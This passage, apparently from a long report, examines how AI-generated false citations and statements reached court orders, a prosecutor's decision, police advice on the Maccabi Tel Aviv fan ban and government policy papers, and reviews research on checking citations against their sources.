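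In the second case, the invented authority was in an official's own reasons. A boy was facing prosecution over something he had allegedly done when he was 11, and his lawyers asked the CPS to reconsider. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that a senior prosecutor decided on 21 April 2026 to continue. The prosecutor's written record of the decision cited *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 appeal ruling, three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers received the record only on 7 October, and by 15 October the prosecutor was explaining in a witness statement why the case did not exist. The false citation had gone uncorrected for more than five months, despite a senior colleague's approval of the decision, and was exposed about a week after the defence could read it.

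The prosecutor said she had meant to cite an older, genuine decision. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles in her record were not in that decision either. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held on 29 October that the error made no difference, because the principles were not wrong in law, whatever their source. The judges therefore did not adopt the fake case. Their reasoning is fair, since a false citation does not make a correct statement of law incorrect, but nobody reading the prosecutor's record could have traced those principles to a real authority.

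Bot Mutiny reports that the Guardian understands the citation came from an AI summary generated by an internet search. The CPS said it has a strict policy that keeps AI out of legal decisions and requires human checks for accuracy. A prosecutor who reads a summary at the top of a search page may not think of that as using AI, and so could easily break such a policy without noticing.

Charlotin also records cases from tribunals in India and Canada. A company law tribunal in Mumbai placed Essel Infraprojects in insolvency proceedings, citing several Supreme Court judgments. Counsel for the company's suspended director alleged that only two of them could be verified. India's Supreme Court treated this as a question of integrity and called for an affidavit listing the disputed citations. The matter was still open in May 2026. Québec's Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award in April 2026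 because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

### Why an error in an order does more harm

When a brief contains a false citation, the opposing side has good reason to attack it, and the judge can catch it if they don't. Once the citation is in an order, nobody has the job of checking it. The winning side has no reason to complain, and the losing side has to tell a judge, who may still be in charge of the case, that the order contains invented material. The losing sides in New Jersey and Mississippi did so, but one had a large law firm and the other was a state government. Litigants without a lawyer are much less likely to find such an error. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* advises litigants to check every adverse decision for hallucinations, since this costs less than an appeal.

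An order also binds people immediately. Although the restraining order named the wrong parties, Mississippi could not ignore it and had to ask the judge to correct it. Other lawyers and judges rely on published rulings, too. If the lawyers who wanted to cite the CorMedix opinion had trusted it, its false account of earlier cases would have spread with a federal judge's authority. The Washington Times quotes Charlotin as saying that the damage to the system is "immensely worse when a judge does it".

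The damage in these two cases was probably small. The Mississippi order stood for three days before Wingate replaced it, and the CorMedix opinion stood for a little over three weeks. Both corrections depended on lawyers who read the rulings closely and were willing to write to the judges.

### How many orders are affected

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, up from 712 at the end of 2025 according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The quarterly number has begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, though the recent figures could still rise if older decisions reach the database late. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and does not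 regard hallucinations as a major problem for the courts overall.

Very few entries in the database concern judges. In August 2025, four of nearly 250 did. Among the 50 newest entries in a copy from May 2026, two named a judge and one named an arbitrator. Vaquill, a legal software vendor, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October 2026, of which about 20 named neither a lawyer nor a self-represented litigant. Judges can account for only some of those 20, but the 20 exclude any entry that names both a judge and a lawyer. On these figures, judges appear in roughly 1% to 4% of entries.

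The database does not require proof that anyone used AI. Charlotin includes a case if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and makes an exception for some judicial decisions where AI use is only alleged. In 42 of the 50 entries from May, the column for the AI tool reads "Implied". The evidence is just as uneven for the rulings and official decisions described above:

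| Decision | What connects it to AI |
|---|---|
| CorMedix opinion, New Jersey | The judge admitted that an intern used ChatGPT |
| Restraining order, Mississippi | The judge admitted that a clerk used Perplexity |
| *Shahid v. Esaam* order, Georgia | Commentators inferred it from the fake cases |
| *Payne v. State* order, Georgia | The database lists an unidentified AI tool |
| Prosecutor's decision record, England | A newspaper reported it; the CPS confirmed only internet research |
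| Insolvency order, Mumbai | The database marks AI use as alleged |
| Arbitration award, Québec | The database marks AI use as implied |

Long before chatbots existed, lawyers and judges copied lists of citations, with their mistakes, from one document to another, so a wrong page number or a misquoted sentence is weak evidence that someone used AI. A complete citation to a case that never existed is much stronger evidence, because without AI a person would have to make it up on purpose or badly garble a real one.

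The number of judges in the database is probably too low. It normally includes a case only when a court discusses the hallucinated material, so it may miss a judge who quietly replaces a faulty order. Neither Neals nor Wingate publicly acknowledged the use of AI until Senator Grassley, who has oversight of the courts, demanded answers. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it does not systematically track even what judges do about suspected AI use in other people's filings. Charlotin also knew of rulings in Latin America that he could not find. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar list with 101 entries, some of them only suspected or disputed. Bot Mutiny reports that Lee told the Guardian the true total could be far higher, because the lower courts leave much of their work unpublished.

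## How did false AI statements reach police advice and policy papers?

The losing side in a court case has a reason to check what the judge relied on, but police advice and policy papers often have no such reader. Their recipients tend to treat the sender as the expert, and the sources may be confidential or listed in a bibliography that nobody reads.

In the best-documented example, a safety advisory group in Birmingham decided in October 2025 to exclude fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match against Aston Villa, a local club, on 6 November. Such groups bring together the council, the police and other bodies to advise on the safety of events. Birmingham City Council was ultimately responsible for the exclusion, but it happened mainly because of advice from West Midlands Police.

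Two investigations have since examined that advice. The police inspectorate for England and Wales reviewed about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews, and Cooke (2026) gave its preliminary findings to the Home Secretary in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), by the Home Affairs Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, draws on those findings and on material the force supplied in confidence.

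### A match that never took place

On 24 October, the force gave the advisory group a written report on the risks. The report said Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. Someone from the force told Cooke's inspectors that the statement came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, and called it "an AI hallucination".

The West Ham match cannot have caused the original ban, because the group had already decided on it eight days earlier. Other false statements reached the group sooner:

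- On 7 October, an officer briefed the group in person. Cooke found nothing materially inaccurate in this briefing, apart from a colleague's remark about the number of flags burned in Amsterdam.
- On 9 October, the group's chair asked the force for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding the visitors, because the proposal had met with objections.
- On 10 October, the force's commander for the match replied with a letter about the disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played the Dutch club Ajax. Some of the letter was wrong.
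- On 16 October, after another spoken briefing, the group decided that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets.
- On 24 October, after the Prime Minister had called the ban "the wrong decision", the group met again. The written report repeated the letter's errors and added new ones, including the West Ham match.

The Home Affairs Committee found that some of the questionable information in the 10 October letter came from an AI search. The letter described organised disorder aimed at Muslims and claimed that people had ended up in the river. The committee also concluded that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam originated in a query to Copilot. It saw this evidence in confidence and did not identify the claims one by one.

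AI-generated material had therefore reached the group's chair before the ban, though its influence is hard to measure. Cooke notes that the 16 October briefing left out the letter's inaccurate claims, but adds that the commanders would have had them in mind when they decided what to recommend. The reference to the West Ham match came after that decision but in time for the review of it. The chair had said the group would rely on the written report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the ban stayed in place.

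### What happened in Amsterdam

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report. Five of them can be set against what the inspectors found:

| The force's report | The Dutch police and official Dutch reports |
|---|---|
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | They deployed 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
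| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was a single report of an assault on one driver |
| Maccabi fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke traces only the West Ham match to AI. Even if Copilot also produced several of the Amsterdam claims, people made some of these errors without it. The Dutch commanders said the figure of 5,000 officers they had mentioned to the force was for a match in Paris. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the force's use of that number for Amsterdam a "professional assumption".

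Nobody can now establish exactly what the Dutch police told the force in their online meeting on 1 October. The meeting was in English, neither side recorded it, and the participants' accounts differ. The officer who attended took notes by hand, turned them into an email and then disposed of them, so the inspectors could not check the email against the notes. When Guildford defended the force's version to MPs, he suggested that politicians had pressed the Dutch police to change theirs. The notes would have been the best evidence of whether the Dutch account had changed, although a mayor's report and a later report by the Dutch justice inspectorate both support that account.

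### Confirmation bias and the real risk

Cooke attributed experienced officers' belief in all this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that fits what one already expects, and the committee agreed. The use of Copilot does not explain that belief. The force had first planned to let the visitors attend, but changed its mind after the conversation with the Dutch police. As far as Cooke could tell, it then asked no police force elsewhere that had handled Maccabi's more recent matches. It consulted Birmingham's Jewish community only after recommending the ban. The officer responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the written report, and some of its material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit.

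The errors fit that diagnosis. Apart from the West Ham match, every item on Cooke's list made the disorder look worse or the Maccabi fans more dangerous, whereas careless copying would produce some mistakes in the other direction. The canal story even turned a victim into a group of attackers. The wording of the Copilot query may have pushed the answers the same way, but that evidence is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell. Either way, officers who expected to read that Maccabi fans were violent had little reason to check an answer saying so.

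The force also had real evidence of risk. In early September it received high-confidence intelligence of tension in the area and of calls for some local people to "arm themselves" before the match. A terrorist had attacked a synagogue in Manchester on 2 October, and fans of a Polish club had caused serious disorder at Villa's ground in 2023. Both investigations accept that the match was high-risk, and neither found evidence that antisemitism motivated the force's advice.

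But much of that intelligence concerned danger *to* the Maccabi fans, while the force's case to the group concentrated on danger *from* them. The difference matters because police might protect likely victims by escorting them and keeping them apart from everyone else, which is an established way of handling risky matches. Keeping visitors away looks more sensible if they are unusually violent. A review by the UK's football policing unit identified Amsterdam as the "tipping point" in the force's thinking. So although the force might have defended a ban on other grounds, the recommendation it gave the group depended heavily on an account of Amsterdam that mixed real disorder with exaggeration and AI-generated falsehoods.

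### Two denials and a correction

The force then gave Parliament the same account. In a letter on 21 November, it told the committee that 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had deliberately targeted Muslim communities. On 1 December, when MPs asked about the West Ham match, Guildford said the reference to it came from "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January 2026, he told them that the force did not use AI and that the reference had come from a Google search. Six days later, he wrote to say that it had come from Copilot.

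The committee accepted that Guildford had not misled it on purpose. The use of Copilot was unauthorised, and nobody had told him about it before he gave evidence. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and he had had five weeks since the first question to find out. The committee called his failure to do so "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He could have discovered that the statement was false without knowing anything about Copilot. If the match had come from Google, there would have been a web page about it that he could have asked to see.

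The Jerusalem Post reports that Guildford announced his immediate retirement in January, after the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious allegations against the police, began an inquiry that month. In an update of 26 August, IOPC (2026) said it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct, the less serious category. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The investigation notices are not findings of misconduct, and disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

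The update describes the report of 24 October as having "underpinned" the ban. This is accurate only for the decision to keep the ban, because the group had already imposed it on 16 October.

### Invented sources in policy papers

In most known cases involving policy papers, the errors were in the references. South Africa published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026, with Cabinet approval. About two weeks later, the news site News24 reported that the draft cited sources that did not exist. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, at least six of the 67 references were fictitious. The minister responsible, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes him as saying the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility.

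The department's head told Parliament that two suspended officials had later acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document without saying so. The head traced the false references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish, but would not confirm that the references had passed from there into the policy. They had gone unnoticed through several rounds of drafting, review and approval. The headline of Whitehead's (2026) report quotes Malatsi as saying "We didn't interrogate the bibliography". The department had planned to publish a new draft in January 2027, but has postponed it to March.

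It is unclear whether any of the policy's proposals depended on the six sources. The minister withdrew the whole draft because readers could no longer trust it. That was a good enough reason, since the draft asked the public to comment on its reasoning. The department has also asked seven outside experts to check the policy positions and their supporting evidence as well as the references, which could show whether any proposals relied on those sources.

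Another South African department, Home Affairs, had the same problem but kept its policy. The Cabinet had recently approved its white paper on citizenship and immigration, whose reference list contained apparent hallucinations. In *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, the department said that someone seems to have generated the list and attached it "after the fact", since the text never cites any of the items. It withdrew the list and said that the policy itself, which came from consultation across government and with the public, was not materially affected.

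This defence is plausible, because removing a source that the text never cites doesn't change the support for any sentence. The lack of citations also means that the list gave readers a false impression of research from the start. A government can choose its immigration goals without academic footnotes, but any factual premises in the paper still need evidence, which the list never provided.

In the United States, the errors were attached to specific factual claims in the "Make America Healthy Again" report of May 2025, on chronic disease in children. The report came from a commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not appear to exist. The epidemiologist named as first author of one, a paper on anxiety in adolescents, said she had not written it. According to Scroll.in, *The Washington Post* also found that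 some web links in the references contained a tag often left by ChatGPT. The White House press secretary called the errors "formatting issues", and the government uploaded a corrected version within hours. The health department said the substance of the report had not changed.

"Formatting" is the wrong word for citing a study that does not exist, because readers take a citation to mean that somebody carried out the research and found a particular result. If nobody did, the sentence cites no real evidence, even if other studies might support it. This affects only the claims that relied on those studies, and the rest of the report depends on its other evidence.

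*Der Spiegel* reported in early 2026 that German researchers had found broken and apparently invented links in reports on cyber threats by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. ENISA acknowledged the faults and said it had used AI for minor editing. Some of the links may have been slightly garbled versions of real addresses, in which case the underlying information could be sound. Even then, readers could not use the broken links to check why the agency attributed an attack to a particular group.

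The consulting firm Deloitte had to correct reports for two governments. In Australia, it charged A$440,000 to review the computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, describe three academic references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation attributed to the Federal Court judgment in Amato's case, which had exposed the missing evidence behind Robodebt debts. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund and replaced the report, saying its findings and recommendations were unaffected.

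The invented quotation was the most serious of these errors, because a welfare department was paying for advice on whether its system complied with the law. If the department had relied on the quotation, it would have misunderstood a ruling about its own field. The advice may still have been right, because the real case was decided on a lack of evidence.

Deloitte's other report was a 526-page healthcare plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Local journalists at *The Independent* found false citations in it in November 2025, and the firm reissued it with corrections, according to iAfrica. Deloitte stood by the report's recommendations and said it had not used AI to write the report, only to support a small number of research citations. This suggests that at least some of the text was written before the sources were found.

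### A real study with its result reversed

A report on Hawaii's electricity contained a different kind of error, which checking whether its sources exist would not reveal. Michael Roberts, an economist at the University of Hawaiʻi, and a doctoral student published the report on 29 June 2026. They argued that the island of Oʻahu needs no new plants burning gas or other fuel, because large solar farms would be cheaper. The state's governor, who supports a proposed gas plant, called the report "baloney".

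The local electricity company pointed out a mistake in the solar prices. According to Civil Beat (2026), the report gave the 2018 price for big solar farms, 8 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, instead of the current 21 to 23 cents. Roberts quickly issued a correction, which introduced the AI error. The revised text said that prices for solar power with storage on the US mainland had been "flat to falling" between 2018 and 2024, when in fact they had doubled. An AI assistant had wrongly summarised a study by Berkeley Lab, a research laboratory in California. "It looked right to me", Roberts told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (*UHERO fellow admits error in energy report came from AI*, 2026). He withdrew the report on 7 July.

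The study was real, as were the cases misquoted in the CorMedix opinion, so someone had to open the study and compare its prices with the sentence to find the error.

Roberts published the original conclusion before the AI assistant wrote the summary, so the conclusion cannot have come from the false sentence. But the sentence helped to defend the conclusion against the correction. The report blamed Hawaii's price rise on "soft costs", such as the cost of getting permits, and argued that reform could bring them down. The cause is probably local if mainland prices stayed flat while Hawaii's roughly doubled or more, but if mainland prices doubled too, much of the increase may have come from outside Hawaii, and local reform could not reverse that part.

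The conclusion also depends on solar prices more generally. The Hawaii State Energy Office's *Review of the Hartley/Roberts Report, Hawaiʻi's Electricity Future* (2026) quotes the report's estimates of the cost of running the system from 2027 to 2050. The total is about $24.7 billion under the main assumptions and $28.0 billion, or about 13% more, if solar and batteries cost 50% more. Whether solar would still be the cheapest option then depends on what the gas plan would cost over the same years. Roberts found that the report had also erred in his favour there, by overstating the cost of the gas project.

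Roberts still says solar is cheapest, and he may be right. The Hawaii State Energy Office is not a neutral critic, since it belongs to the administration of a governor who wants the gas plant. It also had to correct its own study of the options because it had counted one factor twice, according to its *Alternative Fuels, Repowering and Energy Transition Study Updated*. Its main objections to Roberts's report are unrelated to AI. It doubts that Oʻahu could give up 31,500 acres for solar farms, and that the report tested whether the power would stay on through a week of cloud.

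In August, the state's utilities regulator refused to let the electricity company seek bids for new fuel-burning plants. *State regulators question need for more firm power on Oʻahu's grid* (Harriman-Pote, 2026) reports that the regulator was not convinced the island needed more "firm" power, which comes from plants that can run whenever people need electricity. This fits one of Roberts's conclusions, but it doesn't confirm his prices.

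### Sources added after the conclusion

Deloitte, the US health department and South Africa's Department of Home Affairs all argued, in effect, that their findings still held without the false references. They may well be right about some of the findings, just as the English prosecutor's legal principles still held without her invented case. Anyone now deciding whether to act on a claim can judge it by its new source.

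Replacing an invented source with a real one works better for some kinds of claim than for others. One binding judgment can settle a point of law, so a real case that says the same thing as the invented one may be enough. Policy claims about what causes disease or what reduces costs usually rest on a body of research with mixed results, so someone has to weigh that research, not just find a source that agrees.

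Suppose researchers have published twenty studies of a job-training scheme. Six find that it helps people into work, and fourteen find no effect. A report says that the scheme works and cites a study that does not exist. When a journalist notices, the authors search for research that supports the sentence and add three of the six favourable studies. These studies are real and support the sentence, but authors who had read all twenty first would probably have written something else. The search was almost certain to succeed, and it would have succeeded just as easily if the report had said that the scheme has no effect.

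Chris Rudge, the University of Sydney academic who first raised the errors in Deloitte's Australian report, noticed a sign of this in the corrected version. In some places the firm had replaced one false reference with several real ones. Rudge inferred that the original claims had not come from any particular source. His inference is reasonable but not certain, since an author might remember a finding correctly and let a chatbot garble the reference.

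New sources can help to justify a claim, but they can't change how the authors arrived at it. A report that presents them as the basis of its conclusion misstates how the authors reached that conclusion. This matters because readers can rarely repeat the research, so they trust that the authors looked at the evidence with an open mind. If the authors didn't do that for the claims whose footnotes failed, readers have less reason to trust the claims that nobody has checked.

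West Midlands Police also supplied its fullest evidence after the decision. The advisory group accepted the recommendation on 16 October and received the written case for it on 24 October. The committee criticised the group for asking for further justification after the decision, which gave the force an opportunity to "further harden their evidence, to the extent that false claims were made". By then the force had publicly defended the ban, and a report that undermined it would have been embarrassing. Under the *Chenery* rule, an American agency could not have relied on new reasons of this kind in court, but the advisory group was free to accept them.

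Besides replacing the footnotes, authors who want to show that a conclusion still holds need to search for evidence against it as well as for it, and say what changed as a result. Roberts did part of this by checking the whole report after the AI error came to light and disclosing mistakes that had favoured his own side. Dated drafts can also help to show whether the claim or its source came first. If a sentence appears in a draft from 1 March and the authors first opened its source on 20 March, the sentence did not come from that source.

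## How can a statement be checked against its source?

Checking a statement against its source takes several separate steps. A statement can pass the easiest step and still be wrong. For example, the sentence on solar prices misreported a real study.

### Six checks

An American case citation shows how the steps divide. *Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)* gives the parties, the volume and first page of the law report (997 and 762), the exact page relied on (767), the court and the year. Someone who finds this citation behind a sentence in a judgment can ask, roughly in order of difficulty:

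1. Does the source exist? Some decision has to begin on page 762 of volume 997.
2. Is it the source named? That decision has to be *Aves v. Shah*.
3. Does it contain the quotation, word for word?
4. Does the quotation or point appear on page 767?
5. Does the decision, read fairly, support the sentence?
6. Was it still good law on the date that matters?

An index is enough for the first two checks. Finding the quotation requires the full text, and confirming the page requires a copy with the original page numbers. Judging whether the decision supports the sentence requires a reader who understands both. Checking whether the source is still good law requires information from outside it, because a statute's text stays the same when a later act repeals it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for further conditions, including that the authority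 fit the jurisdiction, the court and the stage of the case.

Many of the errors that reach courts would pass a search for the case name. On 19 October 2026, Charlotin's database held 2,203 cases. In 933 of them, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support, according to Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*

### Splitting a text into single claims

Software that checks a long text usually breaks it into single claims first, because one sentence can be half right. Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *ProvenanceTrace*, describe a system of this kind, which they built at the AI company Domyn, mainly for financial work. Their example is a sentence that gives a company's revenue for the fourth quarter of 2025 as $4.2 billion and its net income as $0.8 billion. The system handles it in three steps:

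- **Extraction.** A language model rewrites the sentence as two claims, one about revenue and one about income. Each repeats the company and the quarter so that it makes sense alone.
- **Retrieval.** The software picks out names and keywords, searches the stored documents for them, and ranks the passages it finds by shared words and similar meaning.
- **Labelling.** It compares each claim with the best passages and labels it supported or unsupported. Numbers have to match in value, unit and scale, so a passage about $4.2 million does not support the claim about revenue. A language model takes another look at any claim that is about to fail.

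In a trial on financial questions, the system labelled 87.4% of 23,093 claims as supported. On general questions checked against Wikipedia, it labelled 69.6% of 3,082 claims as supported. These figures don't measure how often the labels were right, because a language model assigned them and nobody compared them with human judgments. The system also cannot tell a false claim from a true one whose evidence the search missed, so "unsupported" can mean either. In the Wikipedia trial, the five best passages included a supporting one only 72.7% of the time. An official who sees a claim labelled "unsupported" should look it up rather than delete it.

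Splitting a statement into separate claims can also lose the reasoning that connects them. For example, given the sentence "The appeal was late because it arrived 48 days after the date on the refusal letter", a checker might extract the two dates, find both in the file and pass the sentence without testing whether the 48-day gap made the appeal late. A useful checker has to treat that inference as a separate claim.

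### How often models invent citations

*Who Checks the Citations?*, published in June 2026 by the Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, tests whether newer models invent fewer cases. The researchers used eight models from late 2023 to late 2025, each the default in the free version of ChatGPT at the time. They collected real court filings that contained invented citations, worked out prompts that could have produced those filings, and gave every model the same 92 prompts. The resulting documents contained more than 8,000 case citations.

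The researchers looked up the citations in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the reference led to a case with a different name. This method covers only the first two checks, so the true error rate was probably higher.

The rate fell from around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase too large to be due to chance.

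Even the lowest rate matters in a document with many citations. If each citation has a probability *r* of being invented, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one invented citation among 40 is 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴⁰. This is about 39% when *r* is 1.23% and about 93% when *r* is 6.57%. Real errors probably cluster, because a model with little information about a topic is likely to get several citations on it wrong. At the same average rate, clustering would leave more documents without errors and put more errors in the others.

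The best models of late 2026 do far better, at least on statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions and checked every section they cited against the Thai statute book. Working from memory, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. At the other extreme, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small model that anyone can download, invented 53% of its citations.

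A search tool helped only the models that used it. Several small models rarely or never ran a search even when they could, and some of them still invented around a fifth of their citations. A public body that runs a small model on its own computers to keep files confidential therefore can't assume that the results for the leading models apply to its own.

The Thai results also do not show that the leading models have stopped inventing American cases. A country has a limited number of statutes with numbered sections, whereas its courts have decided millions of cases with irregular names. Even when a model has the right law, it can reach a different verdict from the court. When the researchers gave the models the exact sections the court had relied on, the commercial models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers.

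### Using AI to find the errors

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can catch bad citations. They took 1,000 short excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They then added 300 statements, most of them wrong, that language models had made about what real cases decided. They scored the systems on 390 of these 1,300 items.

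GPT-5 worked as an agent, choosing its own searches and continuing until it judged the check complete or had taken 30 steps. It kept a running list of every citation, quotation and legal point in the excerpt, marking each as correct, hallucinated or pending. It could look up a citation in CourtListener, open the opinion, search its text and search the web. The researchers compared it with other models and with Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, running Opus 4.8.

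| | GPT-5 with search tools | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of planted errors found** | | |
| No such case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Case does not support the statement | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| **Overall** | | |
| Recall | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
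| F1 score | 55.0% | 68.8% |

The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a low value of either lowers the score. The study's summary gives only recall (0.844) and F1 (0.550) for GPT-5, but these imply a precision of 0.550 × 0.844 / (2 × 0.844 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41, which the full results confirm at 40.8%. About six in ten of GPT-5's warnings were therefore false. About three in four of Claude Code's warnings were correct, but it missed more than a third of the errors.

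Without search tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors, so searching clearly helped. But a larger share of warnings would probably be false in a real document, which is likely to have proportionally fewer errors than the full set of excerpts, where about a quarter of the citations were wrong. Suppose a checker finds 84% of errors and wrongly flags one in ten good citations. If 25 of 100 citations are wrong, it gives 21 correct warnings and about 8 false ones. If only 5 are wrong, it gives about 4 correct warnings and 10 false ones.

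Many false warnings came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. The test included 132 correct citations that could not be found there. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, flagged 66% of these as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code flagged about 11%. The better systems checked other sources. When GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College*, it searched the web, found a later court document that cited the case, and correctly did not flag the citation.

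In about 40% of the excerpts, GPT-5 also looked up the same citation more than once, and it often ran out of steps before it had checked everything. The excerpts had a median of two citations, whereas the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000, so whole documents would be much harder for such a system to check.

Some of the planted errors were unlike real ones. To create a misquotation, for example, the researchers swapped one or two words for synonyms, a change that may be harder to spot than the wholly invented quotations in the CorMedix opinion. Still, the checker found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*.

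### Commercial research tools

Lawyers and judges who distrust chatbots often turn to the AI features of Westlaw and Lexis, which draw their answers from the companies' own legal databases. An earlier Stanford study, published in 2025 and summarised by Demir, tested tools of this kind, some of which their makers had advertised as free of hallucinations. It found that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The tools have changed since then, so those figures are out of date.

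*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a newer Stanford study of a narrower task, tested Westlaw's and Lexis's fifty-state survey tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. The answer key came from a compilation by attorneys at the U.S. Department of Labor. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%.

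Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the answer key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis's tool found only 29% of the laws. One question was whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment pay. Westlaw's tool answered yes for Alaska and cited unrelated sections of the code, while Lexis's tool left out Alabama, which has a statute allowing the deduction.

STARA, a research system that some of the same researchers had helped to develop, scored 83%. Many of its apparent mistakes turned out, on examination, to be laws that the government's attorneys had missed, including self-employment programmes in five states. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's score to 92%. The researchers did not re-mark the commercial tools, so some of the answers counted as errors for Westlaw and Lexis may have been correct. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question,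 so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it. The figures are therefore a rough guide to the products, and more reliable as evidence that an official compilation can also be wrong.

In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender also says that Westlaw's and Lexis's AI often cite cases that "do not stand for the principles" attributed to them. The defender gives the example of an answer about temporary insanity in Missouri that cited a case that did not support it. Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal court dealt with filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

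There is no good current figure for these products' overall accuracy. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the tools change quickly, and that each evaluation tests different tools on different tasks. A court choosing a product would learn more by testing it on a few dozen of the court's own past questions, with answers its staff have already verified.

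### Genuine sources that do not support the conclusion

A search always returns something, even when nothing in the collection answers the question. Demir tested what models do in that situation, using 5,314 passages from American judgments in which a court cites a case and briefly describes the decision. Demir hid the description and asked each model to choose the right one from a list that also offered "none of these". In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the correct answer.

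The six language models still chose a description in 38% to 86% of those items. Most of the models were small, and Demir ran them with little reasoning, so the strongest models might do better. But a vendor might use small, cheap models to check thousands of citations.

Demir reduced wrong citations from 18.4% of items to 9.4% by accepting the answer of the best language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, only when a second model agreed. The second model was of a different kind, one that gives each option a probability instead of writing text. This check also raised the share of items sent to a person unnecessarily from 3.0% to 12.7%. The tradeoff is reasonable for a court, where an extra lookup takes minutes and a wrong citation can lead to a new hearing.

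Checking quotations word for word is of limited use. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested software that assesses job interviews, using answers an AI model had written for the test. For each answer, a model judged whether the candidate had met three criteria and quoted the words it relied on. A simple program then confirmed that the quoted words appeared in the answer.

The quotations were nearly always genuine. In the final test, the program verified them in 608 of 648 judgments, and 34 of the other 40 needed no quotation. But the check hardly changed the results. The software's firm recommendations disagreed with the reference labels in 9 of 200 cases without the check and 8 of 195 with it. In an earlier round, there were 26 disagreements either way.

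Seven of the nine disagreements concerned answers written to contain too little information. In six of them, the software recommended advancing the candidate, contrary to the reference label. A candidate for a support job might say "I made sure the customer was happy". The software can quote this accurately as evidence of problem-solving, but the candidate hasn't said what the problem was or what they did about it.

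AI also produced most of the reference labels, so a disagreement with them is not necessarily a mistake. But the finding about quotations doesn't depend on the labels, because matching text is mechanical. An official reviewing an AI assessment of a benefit claim should expect the quotations to be real and spend the time checking whether they are enough to support the assessment. Even if they are, the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

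### Law that is no longer in force

Similarity search compares meanings by turning each text into a list of numbers. The current and repealed versions of a section of law usually share most of their words, so their numbers are close and they get almost the same score. If both are in the collection, the search can easily rank the repealed one first.

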